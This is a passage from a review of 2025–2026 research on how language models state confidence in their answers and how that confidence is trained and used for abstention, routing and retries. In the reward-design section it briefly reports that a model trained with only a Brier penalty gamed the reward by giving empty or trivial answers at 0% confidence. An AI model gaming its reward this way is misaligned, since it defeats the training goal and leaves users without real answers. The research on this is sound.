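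Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar separation in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured each model's accuracy on a question by having it answer 50 times, then trained a probe to predict that accuracy from the activations before the answer began. In Qwen2.5-7B, this probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. A second probe explained up to 85% of the variation in the confidence the model stated when it rated its chances without solving the problem. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

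That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and probes with perpendicular directions can still make correlated predictions. When Miao and Ungar found the directions by subtracting averages instead, the cosine similarity reached 0.26. Their comparison of ten directions for each signal provides better support, since the sets were almost as far apart as random sets would be.

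When Miao and Ungar requested both a confidence and a solution in a single prompt, the cosine similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chances. But they requested the confidence first and took the activations before the model had written anything, so the request for a solution may have had an effect, while solving the problem could not have. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the evidence that models state better-calibrated confidence after reasoning.

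Steering changed the confidence that Llama 3.1 8B stated on the same mathematics problems. Its average was 45% without steering and ranged from 18% to 86% with it. A steering direction computed from mathematics problems also worked on trivia, so it isn't specific to one subject. However, the direction may partly capture tone, because Miao and Ungar computed it from prompts with added notes that called for different levels of confidence.

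The accuracy probe then determined how far to steer the model on each question. On mathematics, this cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral. The improvement comes from the probe, so an operator who can read the activations could use its estimate instead of steering the model.

Miao and Ungar conclude that these models contain good information about their own accuracy but fail to state it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. On trivia questions, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while probes reached 0.62 to 0.84. A probe shows only that a trained classifier can extract the information, which the model may be unable to use. The amount of information also varies. Kumaran's probe for correctness reached only 0.66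 in a much larger model, perhaps because SimpleQA's questions are harder.

Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence number is little more than a familiar phrase. So was Gemma 4 31B's on MMLU-Pro, where it stated 100% for more than 98% of its answers. Its percentages predicted neither correctness nor the later decision. But when Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to choose from ten phrases instead, its choice predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.82. A stated number can therefore be uninformative because of the format, even when the model has a signal to report.

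### Answering without enough evidence

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model can have evidence against answering and still answer. They gave ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's scores for the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". They did not measure stated confidence.

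The difference between these scores matched what the model did next 97.6% of the time, so it directly measures readiness to answer. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues then identified the components that affect this difference, typically about 5% of a model's total. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which are often too weak to change the outcome. Moderately strengthening the components that favour abstaining cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but also raised abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

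The components don't divide neatly into two opposing groups. When those that favour answering were removed, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%), although the removal should have made them abstain more. These components apparently also help a model tell the two kinds of question apart.

A small classifier trained on the components' activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences did. The models therefore contained evidence that they did not fully use. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the errors that stated confidence is most often needed to detect.

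### A signal for the model, a poor guide for the user

A signal can govern a model's behaviour and still be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. GPT-4o's confidence percentages on SimpleQA would help a user predict which answers it would stand by, but would help much less in identifying the correct ones. Similarly, steering Gemma 3 27B from the boldest setting to the most cautious cut the share of questions it answered from 93% to 33.5%, but raised the accuracy of its answers only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

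If an operator's software prompts a model for its confidence in an answer and then prompts it to decide whether to release that answer, the same mistake can produce both replies, so agreement between them may not be independent confirmation. Another model or a human reviewer would probably provide a more independent check, and so would token probabilities if the model does not reason before answering.

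The link between stated confidence and later decisions is the finding most likely to apply widely, because Kumaran found it in both open and closed models, with and without reasoning. However, none of those models is among today's strongest. The evidence from inside models is narrower because it all comes from open models with at most 35 billion parameters. Miao and Ungar acknowledge that their directions may not stay perpendicular in larger models.

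The cause is also uncertain. Kumaran suggests that current training may reward models for sounding suitably confident or cautious without requiring their confidence to match how often they are right. If so, training that scores the stated number against whether the answer is correct could strengthen the link.

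## Experiments that train models to state confidence

Lin and colleagues were the first to show, in 2022, that a model can learn to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They sorted arithmetic questions into narrow types, such as adding two-digit numbers, and measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. They then fine-tuned the model to state that percentage after every answer of that type. These labels were rough, because an easy question like 10 × 10 could get a low percentage if GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

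"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on about 10,000 questions, mostly addition and subtraction. The training carried over only in part to two other sets of arithmetic questions. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for token probabilities and 0.341 for a fixed percentage for every answer, chosen using the training questions. On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the fixed percentage (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104).

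Putting fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already contained information about how likely its answers were to be right and only had to learn how to report it.

### A reward that counts confidence

Lin and colleagues used fixed labels but thought reinforcement learning would be more principled. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The usual score, or reward, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.6 whether it states 60% or 100% confidence, so this reward gives no credit for reporting doubt. Benchmarks that score only accuracy don't give credit for it either.

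Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The table shows the reward a model gets if its answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
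| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The model earns most by stating 60%. In general, if the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (p − q)²

which is highest when q equals p. The model then earns p², so it also does better by finding a better answer. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 when the model states 80%.

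The reward must include a point for a right answer. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time would average −0.24, while one that gives deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence would lose nothing. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the penalty, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

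A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate confidence, but it has no upper limit. An answer with an accurate confidence of 60% scores about −0.07 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence again scores higher. In a simple prediction game, a model trained with this penalty gave an invalid answer nearly every time. This did not happen on ordinary questions, where its accuracy was only slightly lower than with the Brier penalty.

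### Results inside and outside the training tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence level. The researchers then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

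| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

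The Brier penalty made stated confidence far more accurate on HotpotQA, with little change in the number of right answers. On the other datasets, confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones well, but an ECE of 0.21 means that the percentages differed from actual accuracy by about 20 points on average. An operator could use them to choose which answers to check, but would have to recalibrate them before using them to weigh costs.

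Training on mathematics gave similar results. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the Brier penalty cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 outside mathematics. Accuracy outside mathematics was slightly lower with the penalty (50.9% against 52.5%), but in the HotpotQA experiment it was slightly higher, so there is no consistent sign that the penalty improves a model's answers.

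Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis of doubt. Without the analysis, the model trained with the penalty still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.34 even when the prompt asked for the analysis.

The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, but it was less effective for ranking answers on HotpotQA, where AUROC reached only 0.58 with both models. For Qwen2.5-7B, a simple white-box measure, the average token probability of the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the trained stated confidence. On the other datasets it reached only 0.60.

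### A small model that abstains or flags its steps

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. They first put a confidence threshold in each prompt and set the reward's penalty for wrong answers to match it. The model learned to abstain more, but its abstentions hardly depended on the threshold, and it abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

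They then had the model state its confidence and left the threshold to outside software. For the reward, they averaged the score over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, treating each as equally likely. Apart from a constant factor, this gives the same formula as Damani and colleagues' reward. Training a model to maximise this reward therefore prepares it for every possible error penalty at once.

Their main measure starts with the ratio of right to wrong answers that the software releases. They average the numbers of right and wrong answers over all thresholds, take the ratio, and compare it with the ratio when the model answers everything:

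gain = ln(ratio averaged over thresholds ÷ ratio with no abstention)

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems right. With no abstention, its ratio of right to wrong answers is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. Its confidence averages 75% for right answers and 33% for wrong ones. An answer at 75% confidence passes at 75% of the thresholds, so averaged over the thresholds, the software releases 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a ratio of 1.5. The gain is ln(1.5 ÷ 0.67), or 0.81.

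The gain also equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of average confidence in right answers to average confidence in wrong ones. It therefore measures neither knowledge nor calibration. A model that stated 10% for right answers and 1% for wrong ones would have a very large gain of 2.3, but its numbers would be useless as probabilities.

The table compares the trained model with leading models from 2025 on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the score when each wrong answer loses one point and the software withholds answers below 50% confidence.

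| Model | Gain | AUROC | Accuracy with no abstention | Score per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.207 | 0.706 | 68.0% | 39.8 |
| o4-mini | 0.515 | 0.738 | 52.7% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.071 | 0.699 | 54.4% | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.084 | 0.715 | 29.1% | −37.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward for correctness only | 0.101 | 0.786 | 36.1% | −25.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to state confidence | 0.802 | 0.902 | 39.5% | 17.7 |

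The small model was much better than GPT-5 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but GPT-5 scored more than twice as many points because it could solve many more problems.

Confidence training raised the small model's score by about 43 points compared with training that rewarded only correctness. About seven of those points came from slightly higher accuracy, and the rest from better choices about which answers to withhold.

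Wu and colleagues also trained versions that state a confidence for each step of a solution. The software highlights doubtful steps instead of deleting them, because later steps depend on earlier ones. The training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so the researchers had to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying ten confidences of 80% gives 11%, so a model could give a wrong solution a suitably low confidence without marking any step as doubtful. If they take the lowest step confidence instead, the model must rate at least one step low to rate the whole solution low.

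The version that used the lowest confidence had a gain of 0.301 for single steps, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But 89% of Gemini's steps were right, compared with 54% of the small model's, and Gemini's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy. GPT-5 judged whether each step was right, so these figures depend on its grading.

The researchers then tested the model trained to state a single confidence on SimpleQA's factual questions, without further training. AUROC was 0.704, up from 0.561 before training, so some of the ability to rank answers by confidence carried over from mathematics to factual questions. Accuracy fell slightly, from 6.2% to 5.8%. With a confidence threshold of 50%, the published figures imply that wrong answers fell from at least 80 per 100 questions to at most 46. All of that reduction came from abstaining, since accuracy had not improved. With a penalty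 of 1 point per wrong answer, the model would still lose about 40 points per 100 questions, whereas never answering would score 0.

Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers independently of knowledge. Their results support this for ranking answers by confidence, but much less for the stated percentages. On SimpleQA, the trained model's calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was 0.459. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was similar at 0.451, but both are very poor.

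### When a model almost always states 95%

A model in reinforcement learning learns only from the replies it writes. Wang and colleagues found that small reasoning models rarely state less than 50% confidence, and argue that this limits what a model can learn from a confidence reward. They call the distribution of confidence values a model states before reinforcement learning its confidence prior.

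Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly 60% of the time, but states 95% confidence in 99 out of 100 replies and 60% in the other. If it writes 32 replies to a question, the chance that it never states 60% is 72%. Training then has no example showing that stating 60% earns a higher reward.

Even when the better number does appear, it has little influence. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of the choice, the push towards a confidence value is

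probability of stating it × (its average reward − the average reward over all values)

In this example, the push towards 60% is about 0.001. If the model stated 60% and 95% equally often, the push would be about 0.03, or 25 times as strong.

Their experiments with Qwen3-8B fit this account. When they trained it with Damani and colleagues' reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, and the model kept using only a few confidence values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The same problem may explain why Damani and colleagues had less success with Qwen3-8B than with Qwen2.5-7B, which used a wide range of confidence values after training.

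The remedy is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 replies to each question and set each reply's target confidence to the average of the question's success rate and the reply's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The targets still average 60%, but training on them also teaches the model to give right replies higher confidence than wrong ones.

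The model answers many questions either always correctly or always incorrectly, so 61% of the confidence targets would be exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore use equal numbers of examples for each target value. They train the model on the stated confidence in every reply, but on the reasoning and answer only in correct replies, so that it can learn to state low confidence without copying incorrect solutions.

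The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics sets and eight general ones. All the training used mathematics.

| Training | Mathematics: AUROC | ECE | General: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

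Fine-tuning alone brought the stated percentages closer to the model's actual accuracy on general questions but made them worse at ranking answers. Reinforcement learning afterwards reversed that loss. The fine-tuning also improved both measures for the four other reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. Accuracy on general questions stayed between 44% and 46% in all four rows, so the model became better at reporting its errors but did not make noticeably fewer.

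### A training set with no low numbers

Cacioli tested a method that needs less compute on Gemma 3 4B and preregistered the experiment, including which results would count as failure. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer and state that confidence. The aim was for the model to state in one reply the confidence that would otherwise have to be estimated from ten.

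The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Nearly all the remaining targets were 95%, so the model learned to state 95% for every question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the registered rules required stopping.

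In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. AUROC was 0.501 in a control that shuffled the targets among the questions, so the improvement depended on matching targets to questions. The model trained on matched targets stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% at 95%, so low confidence flagged likely errors, but the stated percentages were not accurate probabilities.

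The retrained model gave this warning, but its accuracy was again about 7.5 percentage points lower than before training. On 1,000 questions, the original model gave 572 right answers and 428 wrong ones. An operator who released only the answers that the retrained model gave with 95% confidence would show 384 right answers and 114 wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and a withheld answer scores 0, the total rises from −712 to 42.

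Cacioli describes the target as the model's consistency, but it is based on how many of the model's ten answers are right, which requires an answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, yet its target is 5%. An operator comparing ten answers to a new question has no answer key, so they could not reach the count's AUROC of 0.999.

The retrained model also scored 77.4% on the exam benchmark MMLU, up from 54.2%. Trivia training is unlikely to have taught it that much. The format of its replies changed, and Cacioli had to use a different program to read each model's answers. The result comes from one model and one training run, so it needs repeating before anyone treats it as a gain in knowledge.

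### Correct or merely consistent

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) study the difference between consistency and correctness in ten small open models. They trained each model to predict its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They used a probe to read the prediction from the model's activations, so the models did not state their confidence in words.

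They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model assigned to the right option. Consistency measured how far the model concentrated its probability on one option, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for certainty. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. A confidence that tracks accuracy would be near zero, while one that tracks consistency would be high.

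Training worked well by the usual standard. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 when the models stated a number before training, and 0.73 when their confidence was measured with probes after training. Part of this increase may come from the switch to probes. The training and test questions covered different topics, but some topics were much more similar than others.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, confidence tracked accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test topics were new, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was very confident about many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option.

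For models trained on arithmetic, stated confidence also switched from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency on medical or science questions. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency. Confidence began to track consistency early in training, but it tracked accuracy only later and only on questions similar to the training data.

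Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can judge how consistent its answers are on any question, but has to learn from examples how often it is right on a given topic. Consistency is still useful in a new field, as its correlation of 0.81 with accuracy shows. But, like repeated sampling, it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If an operator moves a trained model to a new subject, confident, repeated errors will probably pass a confidence filter.

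The study covers only small models that answered without reasoning, and it didn't use confidence stated after training. It therefore doesn't prove that the training methods of Damani and colleagues or Wu and colleagues teach the same thing. Neither group checked whether confidence tracked accuracy or consistency outside the training tasks.

### Learning to abstain or learning to select

In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared two ways to make Qwen3-14B answer selectively. In the first, they trained the model to abstain, using four versions of reinforcement learning with rewards for answering or abstaining, and ran each version three times. In the second, they left the model unchanged and used their selector to decide which answers to release. They trained the selector on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which were right. It used the probability of "True", not a stated confidence.

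The table shows results on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Method | Coverage | False-answer rate | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | 45.3 | 34.1 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 21.5 | 6.1 |
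| Recalibrated filter, no selector training | 20.2% | 23.0% | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 26.4 | 4.5 |

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced wrong answers, but it also removed more than half of the right ones. The selector let through 11 more right answers per 100 questions than the plain filter, with about the same number of wrong ones. Both chose from the same answers, which came from the unchanged model, so the improvement came entirely from better selection. The selector's three training runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the 12 runs of reinforcement learning.

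The comparisons among the four versions of reinforcement learning were inconclusive because the results varied too much between runs. One difficulty, similar to the problem with confidence priors, is that the model has to abstain in some replies before it can learn when abstaining earns a higher reward. Training compares the replies to the same question with each other. If all of them are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the model learns nothing about the threshold. Terven and colleagues used only 504 questions for each run, so a longer or different training programme might work better.

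On NQ-Open, the selector scored below a system that never answers, but it ranked answers better than the original model did, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648. At a threshold of 85%, the grader marked as wrong about a third of the answers the selector released on this dataset.

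## Experiments with routing, second attempts and human review

The software can reduce errors without withholding doubtful answers by sending the question to a stronger model (routing), searching for evidence, having the model try again, or asking a person. All of these take time or money, and they help only if the second answer is better than the first.

### A routing example

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per question and an expensive one costs 10 cents. An operator has 70 easy questions and 30 hard ones. Both models get 66 of the easy questions right, but the cheap model gets only 15 of the hard ones right, while the expensive model gets 24. The cheap model answers every question first. If its confidence in an answer is below 80%, the software sends the question to the expensive model.

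| | Questions sent on | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 0 | 81 | $1 |
| 95% confidence on easy questions, 60% on hard ones | 30 | 90 | $4 |
| Overconfident: 95% on 20 of the hard questions too | 10 | 84 | $2 |
| Underconfident: 60% on 40 of the easy questions too | 70 | 90 | $8 |
| 30 questions picked at random | 30 | about 84 | $4 |
| Expensive model only | 100 | 90 | $10 |

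With good confidence scores, routing matches the expensive model's accuracy at 40% of its price. Overconfidence lets through ten wrong answers to hard questions, six of which the expensive model would have corrected. Underconfidence adds $4 to the cost without improving accuracy. If the model instead understated its confidence by the same amount on every question, stating 75% on easy ones and 40% on hard ones, the operator could compensate by lowering the threshold.

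### Marking students' explanations

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested routing on school mathematics at Khan Academy, an online education organisation. The models read conversations between students and a chatbot and judged whether each student had shown that they understood a particular point. Three experts made the same 2,100 judgements, and their majority view counted as correct. A small model gave a judgement and a confidence. If the confidence was below a threshold, a larger model from the same company made the judgement instead.

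The table shows agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The routed costs are calculated from the published prices and shares.

| Small and large model | Kappa: small | Large | Routed | Sent on | Cost per 1,000: small | Large | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.802 | 7% | $1.64 | $9.49 | $2.27 |
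| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 47% | $0.30 | $6.88 | $3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 13% | $0.39 | $5.59 | $1.09 |

Burleigh did not test random routing. If kappa rises in proportion to the share sent on, random routing would give about 0.79, 0.72 and 0.75, so routing by stated confidence did better in all three cases.

Burleigh attributes GPT-5.4 nano's high share to underconfidence, since its stated confidence averaged about 82% and it was right 88% of the time. But Burleigh chose each threshold by its results, so if nano had understated its confidence uniformly, only the threshold would have changed. A likelier explanation is that nano's confidence separated right judgements from wrong ones less well than Haiku's did (an AUROC of 0.757 against 0.857) and that nano had a wider gap to close.

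Routing with Gemini Flash-Lite closed about 60% of the gap to the large model by passing 13% of the judgements to it, and matched Haiku alone at two thirds of the price. Burleigh treats this routing as a failure because it stayed more than 0.02 below the large model. Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, so there was no threshold between passing on 13% of the judgements and passing on nearly all of them.

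### Routing with a limit on lost accuracy

In their paper on confidence priors, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the small, cheap model and Qwen3.7-Flash as the large, expensive one, on 4,828 mathematics questions. They set the threshold on half the questions and tested it on the rest. The threshold had to ensure, with 95% certainty, that on no more than 1% or 2% of all questions the small model kept the question and got it wrong when the large model would have got it right. Errors that the large model would also have made didn't count.

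Sending every question to the large model gave 82.58% accuracy. The table shows results under the 2% limit for a small model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, with and without the fine-tuning described in the previous section.

| Small model's training | Questions sent on | Large model's tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.9% | 23.3% | 83.33% |
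| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 39.2% | 36.1% | 82.47% |

Routing can be more accurate than the large model alone because the small model gets some questions right that the large one gets wrong. The savings are smaller than the share of questions the small model keeps, probably because these are mostly easy questions that the large model would have answered briefly. The savings also don't account for running the small model.

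With two other reward methods, the software sent on 83% and 99% of questions, and these shares were the same at the 1% and 2% limits. This suggests that the models' confidence offered few usable thresholds. When the models were fine-tuned first, the shares fell to 33% and 51% at the 2% limit. Wang and colleagues compared ways of training confidence. They didn't compare stated confidence with random routing or another signal, so the experiment can't show whether stated confidence is the best signal to route by.

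### Searching when confidence is low

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer factual questions and state its confidence. If its confidence was low, the software retrieved documents and the model answered again. They trained the model with a reward algebraically the same as Damani and colleagues'. The table shows averages over five sets of 500 questions, with only exact matches counted as correct.

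| Method | Accuracy | Questions with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always search | 28.4% | 100% |
| Untrained model's stated confidence | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| DRAGIN, which decides when to search as the model writes | 32.7% | 76.8% |
| Trained model's stated confidence | 41.6% | 48.1% |

In this experiment, using the untrained model's confidence was worse than ignoring it. The trained model did far better, but the comparison mixes two effects because the never-search and always-search rows use the untrained model.

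Results on one of the sets, Natural Questions, suggest that better decisions about when to search can't explain the whole gain. The untrained model got 29.2% right without searching and 25.4% when it always searched. The trained model got 52.4% right while searching on 25% of questions. If its first answers had been no better than the untrained model's, more than nine in ten searches would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Training probably improved the model's answers or its use of the documents it retrieved.

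### Trying again

In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested second attempts by agents, models that act in many steps, in this case by searching the web. The questions came from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. If the agent's confidence in its answer was below a threshold, it started again, up to ten times. If no attempt reached the threshold, the software used the answer in which the agent had the most confidence.

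| Method | gpt-oss-120b: accuracy | Average attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1: accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Majority vote | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2% | 10 | 38.7% | 10 |
| Retry when confidence is low | 52.1% | 3.8 | 41.3% | 5.7 |

Retrying did at least as well as a plain vote, with roughly half the work or less. Ou and colleagues didn't report results for a vote among four or five attempts, which would be a fairer comparison because it would match the amount of work.

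The method worked even though the agents were badly calibrated. When they stated 90–94% confidence, at most 53% of their answers were right, but when they stated less than 70%, almost none were. Stated confidence therefore ranked the answers well enough for the researchers to use a threshold they had set on separate questions.

### When the second answer is no better

The available methods may be unable to improve a low-confidence answer, and a second attempt can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. After reading a passage that confirmed this, the model changed its answer to Anne of Cleves, whom the passage also mentioned.

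Llama 3.1 8B revised its answers to 25,870 questions using retrieved text. Depending on the search method, revision corrected 9% to 13% of the answers and turned about 3% from right to wrong. Revising every answer therefore raised accuracy, and choosing perfectly when to revise could add only about 3 percentage points more. Using the model's stated probability that its first answer was right to decide when to revise added less than 0.1 points. A model trained to predict whether revision would help added 1.1 to 1.3 points, more than one trained to predict whether the first answer was right.

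Two experiments that used model probabilities rather than stated confidence show why routing by confidence needs to be compared with random routing. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a small model checked whether sources supported each claim, and low-confidence claims went to a larger model. This matched the larger model's accuracy at a third of the cost ($2.92 per thousand claims against $8.93), but sending the same share of claims at random was equally accurate and cost $2.81. In *JevCascade* (2026), routing by confidence beat random routing by 2.0 to 7.2 points on five further datasets, but not on every dataset tested.

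### Effort and ability as signals

A model can report more about its work than its confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 38 kinds of task, from coding to moral judgement. After each answer, the model gave ratings from 1 to 10 for its confidence, the effort the task took, its ability, its understanding and three emotional qualities, such as pleasantness.

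Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On hard tasks, each model's best rating beat confidence by 7 to 9 AUROC points on average. That gap overstates the gain an operator could expect, because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results. Effort was most useful for tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence did better when the model only had to recall a fact. Effort remained useful after the researchers allowed for task difficulty and answer length.

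A better way of asking for confidence can remove the advantage of other measures. When GPT-5.2 mini listed four guesses with a probability for each, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.89, the same as ability. For the two open models in the same comparison, effort still had a much higher AUROC than confidence.

The researchers also had models reflect before answering hard questions and allowed them to abstain. Without reflection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer. This rose to 35.2% when it reflected on its confidence, 39.4% when it reflected on effort, and 41.5% when it reflected on confidence, effort and ability together. GPT-5.2 mini gained only about one percentage point from any of these. The experiment did not test routing, and an effort rating such as 7 can't be read as a probability.

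### Agents and whole tasks

If an agent takes ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If an agent states 95% confidence in each of ten independent steps, the implied chance of completing the task is about 60%. If the true chance per step is 90%, the task has about a 35% chance, so overstating each step by five points overstates the whole task by about 25. Real steps are rarely independent, because an agent may notice a mistake and fix it, or build on it. Researchers therefore usually ask the agent for the chance that the whole task will succeed.

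In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a separate copy of the model doing the work to estimate the chance of success on 100 difficult programming tasks, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
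| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the code did not help the models tell success from failure, although with 100 tasks the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. Asking several models wouldn't have helped much either. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction about success or failure in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

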